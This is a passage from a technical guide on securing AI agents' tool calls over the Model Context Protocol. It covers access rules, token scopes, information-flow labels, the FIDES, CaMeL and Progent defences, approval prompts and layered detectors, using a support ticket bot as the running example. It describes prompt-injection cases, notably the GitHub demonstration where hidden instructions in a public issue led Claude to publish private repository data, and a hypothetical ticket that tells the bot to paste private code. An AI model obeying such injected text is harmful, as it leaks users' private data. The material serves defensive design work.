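The simplest rules are based on roles. A company defines a role called "support bot", lists what that role may do and assigns the bot to it. An auditor can read the list in a minute. But roles are coarse, and a company that creates a new one for every exception soon has too many to manage.

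Attribute-based rules check properties of the caller, the resource or the situation. Whether a repository is public is an attribute, so the ticket bot's policy combines a role with one. A single attribute-based rule can cover thousands of repositories, including ones that don't exist yet, but it gives the wrong result whenever someone records an attribute incorrectly.

Relationship-based rules grant access based on connections between people, groups and resources. A developer might be allowed to read a database table because she belongs to the team that owns the table's project. Google developed a well-known version called Zanzibar. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* recommends this approach for agents because the software can check each call against a particular resource and not just a broad label. AuthZed sells an implementation, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation,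 but the approach suits the example company's developers, whose access changes as they move between teams. For the ticket bot, which has one job and no team, it would add work for little benefit.

### Hiding a tool

The company could instead leave `read_file` out of the list of tools the client gives the model. This is worth doing for tools the bot never needs, because it shortens the model's input and removes some opportunities for mistakes.

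Hiding a tool only makes the model less likely to call it. The server will still carry out any request with a valid token, perhaps from a script that the agent runs or another client with the same account. A client might also go on offering a tool after the company has withdrawn it, because servers have been able to specify how long clients may keep a copy of the tool list since July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol release notes.

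Hiding a tool also blocks every use of it. The ticket bot needs `read_file` for public documentation, so the tool has to stay on the list, even though the bot could also use it to read `billing-service`. Only a check on the call's arguments can allow the first use and block the second.

AuthZed similarly warns against treating tool annotations as permissions. Labels such as "read-only" help a client decide when to show a confirmation box, but they don't block a request that bypasses the box.

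### What the MCP specification requires

The Model Context Protocol adapts its authorisation rules from OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the process begins when a client contacts a protected server without a token. The server rejects the request with status code 401 and directs the client to its authorisation server, a separate service that issues tokens. The client opens that service in the user's browser, where the user approves access. The client then receives a one-time code, exchanges it for a token and includes the token in every later request.

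To prevent a token issued for one server from working on another, the client must name the MCP server it wants the token for. The server must check that the token was issued for it and reject any other. The example company's ticket server would therefore have to refuse a token issued for the company's code-host server, even if the token was genuine and belonged to an employee.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits a server from forwarding the client's token to the service behind it. The server must instead use a separate token from that service's own authorisation server. AuthZed adds that an attacker who compromises the agent could use a forwarded token to act as the user on every connected platform.

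A token carries scopes, which are labels such as `files:read` that describe what it permits. If a request needs scopes that the token lacks, the server should answer with status code 403 and list them. The client can then ask for a new token, which is called step-up authorisation. It should request its old scopes along with the new ones so that it keeps the access it still needs. As a result, an agent's token tends to gain permissions over a long task, and no routine step removes them.

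The specification leaves a lot to the people who implement it:

- Authorisation is optional, and the rules apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server running on the user's own machine should take its credentials from the environment, which is how many broad personal tokens end up on developers' laptops.
- Each server's developers decide which scopes exist and what they mean. The specification allows a server to base the required scopes on a call's arguments, but doesn't require it.
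- It doesn't define who may use which tool on which resource. A company has to supply that policy itself.

An optional extension lets organisations use their employee login system to manage centrally which servers people can access. The ticket bot's rule about private repositories needs finer control than this.

A policy can also lose detail on its way into a token. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The software records this correctly but then issues a token with a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the token, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

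α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) the tokens and checks that implement it, and E the effects those allow. The function α translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. Put simply, the software must never allow more than the user approved. For the ticket bot, a scope called `tickets:write` would fail this test if it also allowed the bot to close tickets.

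Gateways that read only a request's headers have the same problem. The headers contain the tool's name but not its arguments, so the gateway can't distinguish a request involving the documentation from one involving `billing-service`.

### The GitHub demonstration

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs, shows how much damage an agent can do using only authorised calls. In its example, a user has connected Claude Desktop to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account has a public repository containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository.

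The researchers, playing the attacker, filed an issue containing hidden instructions for an agent in a public repository. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the repository's open issues, it read the issue and followed the instructions. It read the user's private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. The attacker could then read the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

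By default, Claude Desktop prompts the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring what the agent does.

GitHub's server had no bug to fix. The agent was using the user's access, which allowed it to read the issue, read the private repositories and open a pull request. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the case an example of his "lethal trifecta" because the one server provided access to private data, exposure to a stranger's text and a way to publish.

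Giving the agent a token for only the public repository would have stopped the attack, because its request for private files would have failed. But the user could not then have used the agent for private projects, which make up the bulk of most developers' work.

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) implements it as a short script in a gateway. The first call that names a repository locks the session to it, and the script refuses later calls that name another. In Docker's test, a call to read a file in a public repository succeeded and the next call, for a file in a private one, failed. The test used two prepared calls and didn't repeat the whole attack, but the rule would very likely have worked there too because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The script also shows that a gateway can evaluate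 what is inside a call by reading its arguments, which AuthZed argues gateways can't do. However, a gateway would need another service to find out who owns a repository.

The rule preserves full functionality only for work that fits inside one repository, although Invariant Labs claims that it does so within authorised boundaries and Docker calls it "bulletproof". The rule would stop a developer's agent from updating a shared library along with the programs that use it. It would also stop an agent from reading a public bug report and then looking for the cause in private code, even if the agent never published anything.

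Someone also has to define a session, particularly now that the protocol no longer has sessions. If the lock expires while the conversation continues, text from the first repository is still in the model's context when the agent opens the second. Some calls, such as a search across all of a user's projects, don't name a repository, so the rule has to handle them separately.

### Rules about where data may go

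In the GitHub case, reading private files was harmless until the agent published them. Information-flow control targets this combination of reading and publishing by labelling each piece of data, carrying the label along as the agent works, and checking it before any data leaves the system.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two sources, only people entitled to read both may read the result:

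R = R₁ ∩ R₂

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives a rule for outgoing calls. The software allows a call only when S ⊆ R, where S is the set of people who will receive the data and R is the set of people permitted to read it.

Suppose only Ana and Ben may read a private file, and anyone may read a public issue. An agent that has read both has the label {Ana, Ben}. It can send Ben a message but can't open a public pull request, because anyone could read it. This rule would have stopped the GitHub attack at its last step, while still letting Ana's agent compare as many private repositories as she liked.

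The rule also blocks some legitimate work. After reading a private file, the agent couldn't post an unrelated public comment, because the software can't trace parts of a model's output to particular inputs and so must treat everything in the context as having contributed. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives an example in which an agent is allowed to query a confidential database. From then on, its whole session counts as confidential, and the software blocks a later upload to an outside service. Someone therefore needs the authority to release data deliberately (declassification), for instance to publish release notes about private code.

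The second label records integrity, meaning whether the data came from a trusted source. One untrusted input makes the whole context untrusted, and the software can then forbid actions with serious consequences. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the ticket bot from posting any comment after reading a ticket, because every ticket comes from a customer and is therefore untrusted.

### FIDES, CaMeL and Progent

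Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to reduce this problem. It stores an untrusted tool result in a variable and shows the agent's main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from them, a second model with no tools reads them and returns an answer in a fixed format. For the ticket bot, the answer might be "billing", "bug" or "other". An injected instruction can then cause a wrong category but can't give the main model a new command.

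Restricting a source to a fixed format doesn't make its answer trustworthy. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may reply only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft has approval for release. A "yes" is enough to send confidential data outside the organisation, so the software must also check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the models further. *ToolFence* (2026) explains that a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any untrusted data. A restricted interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, while a quarantined model extracts details from untrusted text. For example, if a support worker asked for a customer's plan, the program would read the ticket, extract the customer number, look up the plan and post it. The ticket can't add a step, but it could contain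 someone else's customer number, so the policy should also require that number to come from a trusted field in the tracker. CaMeL checks the origin of the data at each call because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, permission to send email doesn't make a particular email safe.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tool names and arguments and doesn't track data. The rules are much like the ticket bot's policy, but a language model writes them for each task and updates them as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for that. Once the agent has found Alice's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to her.

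A separate program, an SMT solver, compares the old and new rules mathematically. The new rules take effect at once if they allow nothing extra; otherwise, a person or program has to approve them. An injected email might persuade the model to propose a rule for forwarding the inbox, but the solver would identify it as an expansion. The protection then depends on the approver, and one of the available settings approves every expansion automatically.

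All three systems have results on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Liu used to test detectors. The later tests come from teams presenting rival systems. *SecureClaw* (June 2026) adapted the published code of CaMeL and Progent. *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) compared Progent with its own system using handwritten rules.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues, May 2025 | 0% | 8% more tasks than a basic agent under enforced policies |
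| Progent | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Reported as maintained |
| Progent | *SecureClaw*, June 2026 | 3.8% | 60.8% of tasks without an attack |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw*, June 2026 | 0% | 29.9% of tasks without an attack |
| Progent | *Bounded Agents*, August 2026 | 0% | Under attack, 59.7% of banking and 88.5% of workspace tasks |

FIDES gets its security from its policy checks. When Costa and colleagues switched them off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. The benefit of hiding data in variables was that the agent could finish more tasks without violating the policies. The gain was 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length.

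*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing tracker, later reported less favourable results for FIDES. In its test, FIDES recognised 17 of 40 cases where untrusted data changed an agent's decision without appearing in the resulting call. It also raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases where the data had no influence on the action. The test measures how well FIDES traces influence, not how often attackers succeed, but false alarms at that rate would block a lot of ordinary work.

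CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* test, which is consistent with up to about 0.5% of such attacks succeeding. It completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent completed 59. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. The disagreement may come from the models used or from *SecureClaw*'s adaptations, and buyers would need to test CaMeL on their own tasks to find out. *ToolFence* also found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences, partly because it writes a program for each request. More generally, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* considers many flow-tracking methods too slow for agents that must respond quickly.

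Progent's attack success rate varied between 0% and 3.8%. Progent enforces its rules deterministically, so the difference probably comes largely from the rules themselves. Good rules take work to write, and for *Agent-Sentry* (2026), researchers had to write policies by hand for three kinds of agent that Progent's release didn't cover. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that such a system can fail when its rules are incomplete or harm occurs outside tool calls.

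### Human approval

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users approve prompts without reading them, although people often take it as proof. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts concerned a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 990, or 99%. A reviewer who approved 930 might have refused all 10 harmful actions or none of them.

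Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* provides better evidence from paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands slipped into their prompts. Anthropic also noticed approval fatigue among Claude Code's actual users within weeks of release.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the work was going wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent if the user pays attention and understands the work. Anthropic doubts that this approach will suit systems with many agents. It also doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, and recommends that administrators set firm boundaries for them instead.

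Approval prompts for single tool calls are particularly poor at revealing an attack like the one on GitHub, because developers open pull requests every day. If the software also tracked where the data came from, the prompt could show that the pull request would publish text from a private repository, which would give the user a reason to refuse.

The company can also ask users for approval less often. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related calls if all of them stay within what the user agreed to. They also suggest telling the user what extra access a request would allow.

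The July 2026 version of MCP gives servers a standard way to ask for confirmation during a call. The server replies that it needs an answer, and the client resends the call with the answer. The database company Supabase plans to use this before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. The server receives the answer through the client, so it has to trust the client to have asked a person.

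When no staff are available overnight, the ticket bot could queue a sensitive action for approval. By the time someone approves it, the customer may have changed their email address or withdrawn the request. The access-control layer therefore has to check the call again when it runs and confirm that its arguments match those the staff member approved. Withdrawing the approval may not stop a call the bot has already sent.

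## What the four controls cover together

Access rules keep the ticket bot out of private repositories, but they don't check what it writes in a comment. The other three controls have different gaps. Following one attack through the ticket bot shows which gaps the controls can cover for each other.

### One ticket and four controls

Suppose an attacker files a ticket about a billing error. In the ticket, the attacker instructs the bot to open a file in the private repository `billing-service` and paste its contents into a comment that people outside the company can read. All of the bot's calls go through a gateway that runs the four controls. The table shows what each control receives and what it can do.

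| Step | Detector | Access-control layer | Broker | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot requests the ticket | Nothing | The bot's identity and the ticket number; allows the call | The approved request; attaches the tracker's key | The ticket number; finds nothing private |
| The tracker returns the ticket | The full text; may flag it | Nothing, unless it keeps a history | The response; removes any keys | Nothing |
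| The bot asks for the private file | Nothing | The repository and its status; refuses the call | Nothing, because the call stops here | Nothing, because the call stops here |
| The code host returns the file, if a rule allowed the call | Source code; probably finds no injection | Nothing, unless it keeps a history | The response; removes any keys it recognises | Nothing |
| The bot posts the comment | Nothing | The ticket number; allows the call | The approved request; attaches the tracker's key | The comment's text; may recognise private content |

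The detector is the first control that can stop the attack, but it may miss the injection. The access-control layer is next, and under the policy described earlier, it stops the attack no matter how cleverly the attacker wrote the ticket.

The last two rows matter only if an administrator has relaxed that policy, perhaps so that the bot can help diagnose bugs. The access-control layer then allows the comment, because the bot is permitted to comment on this ticket and the rule doesn't cover the comment's text. Only the output filter can then stop the comment, and to do so it has to recognise source code that may contain no key or other distinctive string.

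### The same attack with one control

If the company has installed only one of the controls, the bot's environment contains a code-host token that can read every repository, unless that control is the broker.

With only a detector, the defence depends on the detector flagging the ticket and the software withholding it, so that the bot never reads the instruction. If the detector misses the ticket, the bot can post the file, and possibly the token too. A customer who asks to see some code isn't obviously an attacker, so a miss is quite likely here.

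An access-control layer on its own stops the attack as long as every call passes through it. But the bot still holds the token, so if it can run scripts, it can contact the code host directly and bypass the gateway's rules. The attacker could also ask for something the rules allow. The bot can read every ticket in the support queue and comment on any of them, so an attacker who asks for another customer's complaint could succeed even though the request for source code failed.

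With only a broker, the attacker doesn't get the token but still gets the source code, because the bot's requests look routine. The company could limit the broker to public repositories, as CapSeal's design would allow, so that it rejects the request for the file, but the broker would then be serving as the access-control layer.

An output filter on its own can block the comment if the code contains something recognisable, such as a key that a developer left in it. The company could also register its source files with the filter, which would then block exact copies but not a description of how the billing system works. Blocking all code in comments would be more thorough, but it would prevent the bot from quoting examples from the public documentation. The filter would not stop an instruction to close every open ticket, because closing a ticket sends no private data.

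### Five ways an attack can end

A leaked document is only one possible outcome of an attack. In the table below, a "misused key" is a key that the attacker uses through the agent to do something the rules forbid. A "destructive authorised action" is a harmful action that the rules allow, such as closing tickets when that is part of the bot's job.

| Outcome | Detector | Output filter | Vault and broker | Access-control layer |
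|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Less likely: may flag the injection | Less likely: recognises many keys, but not encoded ones | Prevented: the agent never receives the key | Less likely: rules can block files that contain keys |
| Misused key | Less likely: may flag the injection | Unaffected: the call may contain no private data | Less likely: limits hosts, methods and quotas | Prevented: refuses the call |
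| Leaked document | Less likely: may flag the injection | Less likely: recognises some private content | Unaffected: attaches the usual keys | Prevented if a rule refuses the read; otherwise unaffected |
| Destructive authorised action | Less likely: may flag the injection | Unaffected: no private data leaves | Unaffected: the request is a permitted one | Unaffected: the rules allow it |
| Data sent with an attacker's own key | Less likely: may flag the injection | Less likely: may recognise the data | Prevented: rejects keys supplied by the agent | Less likely: can refuse uploads made through tools |

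"Prevented" applies only if the software works and the agent has no way around it. For the broker, the agent must have no other network route and no stray keys in its files. An egress control that checks credentials can also prevent the outcome in the last row, as Anthropic's did after the Claude Cowork upload.

The broker must also control where it sends the key. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's guide from the security company Sophos, warns about generic proxies that add a key to any request the agent writes. A fooled agent can address the request to the attacker's server, and the proxy will send the key there. McKerchar's remedy is a "sealed" tool, where the agent chooses only the parameters and a separate process builds the request. The agent can then use only services for which someone has defined a tool. McKerchar also found no single project that offered the whole design.

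The detector makes all five outcomes less likely but rules none of them out. It is also the only one of the four controls that affects destructive actions the rules allow. A company can limit such actions in other ways, such as requiring approval before the bot closes more than ten tickets in an hour.

### What two controls miss together

If one control misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%, it is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 2% get past both. That is correct only if the misses are independent. In general, if two controls miss shares a and b of the same attacks, the share j that both miss lies within these limits:

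max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because every attack that both controls miss counts towards each control's own miss rate. The lower limit is above zero only when a and b add up to more than 1, because the two groups of missed attacks must then overlap. If the controls miss 10% and 20% of attacks, j can be anywhere from 0, where each control catches everything the other misses, to 10%, where the weaker control catches nothing that the stronger one missed.

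Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact value:

j = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two controls' misses. With the figures above, j = 0.02 + 0.12ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 would let 6.8% of attacks through, more than three times the 2% we get by multiplying the two miss rates.

A control that never receives the relevant data misses every attack of that kind, and its miss rate is 1. Both limits then equal the other control's miss rate, so the extra control adds nothing. Chu's theorem about attacks localised at another layer describes this case. For example, a detector that scans only what employees type gives no protection against a malicious ticket that the bot fetches, however accurate the detector is.

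False alarms add up because any one control can interrupt the task. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an email-based prompt-injection challenge that tested four defences separately and all at once. Three of the defences were classifiers, each set to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. The combination could therefore flag almost 15% of harmless emails, or about 14% if the false alarms were independent.

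### How much the misses overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap among a set of 174 pattern rules and four language models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 actions proposed by agents, including 560 that a sound system should block.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
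| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts these results into an effective number of layers:

n = ln j / ln √(ab)

Two independent checks would score n = 2. The rules and the judge together scored 2.06, while the two judges together scored 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. Using judges from different vendors gave no clear advantage. A company that already has one model checking actions would therefore probably gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another model.

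Improving an existing check can also help the whole defence less than it improves that check's own score. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught no harmful action that a stack of three judges had missed.

These results don't justify multiplying miss rates. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few to establish that the two controls' misses were independent. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang's rules also matched patterns in an action's text, whereas the ticket bot's access rules check the bot's identity and the repository's status.

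Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past several checks at once, but a real attacker can keep changing a ticket until it gets past them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran adaptive attacks on a seven-part defence for chat models. They also combined the results for each part to predict how many attacks would get through. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to compare, the prediction was too low. They predicted that the defence would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Their attacks were jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, so the figures don't apply directly to agents. But they are a good reason to test the complete system as well as its parts.

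### Experiments with combined defences

Several experiments have tested combinations of controls on agents. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) combined a small detector with a model that checks whether an attacker has hijacked the agent's goal. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. The combination stopped more attacks than either check alone, but most of the test attacks were of one narrow type.

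Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, attacked an agent that had working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts. Their defence combined a pattern detector with rules for tool calls. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, 27.2% of the 169 attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. In a separate test of ordinary work, the defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls. However, the researchers wrote seven of the rules for the resources in their test, and they didn't test the two layers separately. They also counted an attack as stopped if the software sent the call to a person for review, but nobody is watching the ticket bot to do that review.

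*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what one control contributes. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacking model made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Input screening alone | Severe leak by round 39 |
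| Output filter alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences except the output filter | 23 minor leaks in 500 rounds |

Deep and colleagues emphasise that only configurations with the output filter had no leaks. But the last row is also good evidence for combining weaker defences. Each secret in a reply added 0.3 to the leak's severity score, and none of the 23 leaks scored above 0.1, so none contained a complete secret. Each of the remaining defences had leaked severely within 277 rounds when used alone. Together they protected the secrets for 500 rounds, though in only one run.

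The filter's perfect record doesn't prove that no secrets leaked. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the chatbot's instructions, and the scoring software searched for the same text, so both could have missed an encoded secret. The paper also reports a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems.

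Combining defences at the same point may help less than combining defences at different points. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested two defences that work through the agent's prompt. With both in place, data still got out in 17 of 30 runs. A list of approved domains blocked every attempt, although it can't stop a leak through an approved domain.

A detector can make an agent less useful. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares defences on the same 76 tasks. A classifier reduced successful attacks to 7.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. Another defence had a model choose the relevant tools before the agent started and hid the rest. It let through 6.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks. Hiding tools therefore stopped about as many attacks as the classifier with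 no measurable loss of usefulness, although it isn't a real permission check. The paper's own system, which also checks the scope and order of calls, let through an estimated 2.0%. That estimate comes from recorded runs, so the system's effect on live work is unknown.

Limiting the choice of tools can't stop an attacker who changes what a permitted tool does. *ToolFence* found that authorising the tool and its general effect still allowed attackers to choose the arguments. Its full system also checks the arguments. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.4% to 5.1%, but tasks took 1.8 times as long.

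### Finding out which control did the work

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* that switching off a layer and counting the attacks that then get through can be a misleading measure of the layer's contribution, though it is the usual one. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway for MCP tool calls that their group developed. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a classifier.

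In a run of 25,000 prompts, 7,453 reached this classifier. It classified 1,342 of them as harmless, but the gateway still blocked all but 12 of those, because by default it blocks any uncertain input that its release rules don't clear. Much of the classifier's apparent protection came from this default, so replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made almost no difference.

Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what the gateway did with the inputs the classifier would have checked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş suggest also keeping the classifier in place but forcing it to give the same answer every time. When they made it label every input harmless, the gateway released 152 inputs, all of them attacks. The classifier could therefore help block those attacks, but improving it could not make the gateway release any harmless request it was wrongly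 blocking.

A company can run this test on any of its own controls. If forcing a detector to return "safe" doesn't change the outcome of a set of known attacks, either other controls are already stopping them or the detector's result isn't reaching the software that should act on it.

### The order of the checks

The order in which a gateway applies the controls also matters. A sensible order for one tool call is:

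1. Check the call against the access rules.
2. Check its arguments for private data.
3. Attach the key and send the request.
4. Remove any keys from the response.
5. Check the response for injections.
6. Pass the response to the model.

Authorisation comes before the broker attaches the key, because a refused call doesn't need one. If the broker attached the key first, a copy could end up in the error message or log entry for the refusal. The output filter also has to run before the broker, or it would find the company's own key in every legitimate request. A check on whose credential the request carries has to run after the broker, because it needs the finished request.

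A service may repeat the key in its response, for instance in an error message. The broker should remove the key before the detector runs, especially if the detector belongs to an outside supplier. The detector has to finish before the model receives the text. If it runs alongside the model to save time, the model may read an injection before the detector raises an alarm.

If the software finds an injection, it can remove the injected text and keep the rest of the response. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that uses a language model to do this while preserving the original format. The ticket bot could still answer the customer's real question, but the filtering model also has to read the attacker's text.

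The controls' own logs can leak secrets too, and AWS counts them among the outputs to check. If a filter blocks a comment because it contains a key and then logs the whole comment, it has copied the key into the log. The filter could instead log the name the vault uses for the key, which would be enough for the company to know which key to revoke.

One control can also use another's results. In the defence that Zhao and colleagues tested, the detector passes its results to the tool-call rules, which make the decision. The ticket bot's gateway could similarly let the bot read a suspicious ticket but hold any comment it writes afterwards. A false alarm would then delay one reply without hiding a customer's ticket from the bot.

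This depends on the software labelling its inputs correctly. In the same study, attacks through group chats succeeded every time against all five models without the defence. The agent's software passed strangers' messages to the model in the role reserved for its user.

### When a check fails

Any check can crash or time out, so the company has to decide in advance what happens when one does. A control that fails closed blocks the call, while one that fails open lets it through. Failing closed is safer, but it lets anyone who can overload the detector stop the ticket bot from working. The company could let the bot continue to read its own documentation and hold all public comments until the detector is working again.

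An uncertain verdict requires a similar decision. One judge in Yang's test asked for human review of 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those requests count as stopping them, but 9.8% if the software carries on because no reviewer is available. When nobody is available to review an action by the ticket bot, the gateway should hold it.

### Safe decisions that combine badly

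A system can publish a secret even when each of its checks works reasonably on its own. Elad Meged of Novee Security reported this problem in July 2026, after the tests of three vendors' coding agents described earlier. In Anthropic's case, the software approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the output by default. Meged told Help Net Security that neither decision was wrong alone.

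The other vendors' agents also failed where one stage handed work to another. Google's software ran a command without enforcing a restriction the operator had set. In OpenAI's agent, one stage could leave material in a shared workspace that a later stage treated as trusted. All three vendors have released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. But Meged says each of Anthropic's earlier patches showed him where to look next.

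Testing each control separately would probably miss this kind of flaw, because a rule about commands and a rule about comments can both score perfectly if each test covers only one decision. Meged recommends checking again when a later stage uses the output. At the example company, the bot's permission to read a file shouldn't count as permission to publish its contents. Information-flow labels can enforce this distinction. Meged also advises companies to trace everything an agent writes to the next stage that uses it, and to look for stages with broader access or a public audience.

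### One gateway for everything

A single gateway makes much of this coordination easier. It can apply the checks in the right order, keep a history of what the bot has read and record the whole attack in one log. The company also has only one set of rules to maintain.

But the four controls then share whatever weaknesses the gateway has. A flaw in how it reads requests could affect every check, and an attacker with its administrator account could turn them all off. Suppose an attacker can bypass or take over the gateway in a share g of attacks, and that the controls inside it together miss a share j of the rest. The share that succeeds is

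g + (1 − g)j

If g is 1% and j is 2%, about 3% of attacks succeed. Even perfect controls inside the gateway couldn't reduce this below 1%.

A complicated gateway can also have faults that nobody notices. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that BARBICAN's behaviour differed from its documentation in ten ways. A wrong setting had been distorting the text its classifier received, but correcting it barely changed the gateway's overall accuracy, so the fault had been hard to detect from that score.

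The company can keep some protection outside the gateway. If the code host issues the bot a token that works only for public repositories, it will refuse to return `billing-service` even if the gateway approves the request. Running the broker on a separate machine with its own administrators would also prevent an attacker who takes over the gateway from copying the keys, though the attacker could still misuse them through the broker, within its limits. Both measures add work, but the narrow token barely restricts the bot, which doesn't need private code.

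### Inputs or actions

An article from O'Reilly argues that companies defend the wrong perimeter when they rely on filtering inputs. Attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so a filter can't have a complete list of what to look for, but a rule can check definitively whether a payment exceeds a limit. In the article's example, a rule with a $50,000 limit rejects an agent's attempt to approve a $1.2 million invoice, without having to identify the injection. McKerchar similarly advises companies to assume that attackers will compromise the model and to use controls outside it to limit the damage.

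This is convincing for actions with clear limits, such as payments or access to a repository. It is less helpful for the ticket bot's comments, which are free text. The O'Reilly article recommends human review and reversible actions for decisions that require judgement. But the bot has no reviewer at night, and nobody can reliably take back a comment once a customer has read it.

The article also opposes using a second language model to check actions, because an attacker could fool that one too. Yang's results suggest that this objection is too strong. In a set of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and other infrastructure, the pattern rules missed 46, which would have gone ahead without another check. Each of the four judges caught 43 to 45 of those, counting requests for human review. The judges would probably do worse against someone trying to fool them.

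The main argument for inspecting inputs is that a permitted call can conceal an attack. Suppose an injection in a ticket makes the bot post a comment telling a customer to send their password to a new support address. The access-control layer allows the comment because the ticket is in the right queue. The broker attaches the usual key, and the output filter finds no company data. The ticket is much easier to recognise as an attack than the comment. Zhao and colleagues add that rules for tool calls apply only after the model has read the injection, and by then the injection may already have influenced the model's plan and reply.

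For the ticket bot, narrow access rules should still come first, because they limit what an attacker can do when the detector misses something. They also take little effort to set up for a bot with only a few tasks. The detector is then most useful on the tickets, which strangers write, and for actions that the rules have to allow so the bot can do its job.

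## Several clients sharing the same tools

Three clients read tickets: the ticket bot, the desktop assistant used by support staff, and the code editor, where developers open tickets when a customer reports a bug. A malicious ticket may therefore reach an agent that has weaker defences or more access than the bot. The damage it can do depends partly on how the three clients connect to the code host, the ticket tracker and the customer database.

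### Four ways to connect the clients

The company could give each client its own keys. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as usual for a team running Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and an in-house ticket bot, with copies of the keys on every laptop and build machine. Three clients that each use five services need 15 keys, and more if every employee has a separate set.

Alternatively, someone creates a token for the first client and copies it into the others. This shared token needs every permission that any of the clients needs:

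shared permissions = assistant's ∪ editor's ∪ bot's

The bot can then read private repositories, simply because the editor has to.

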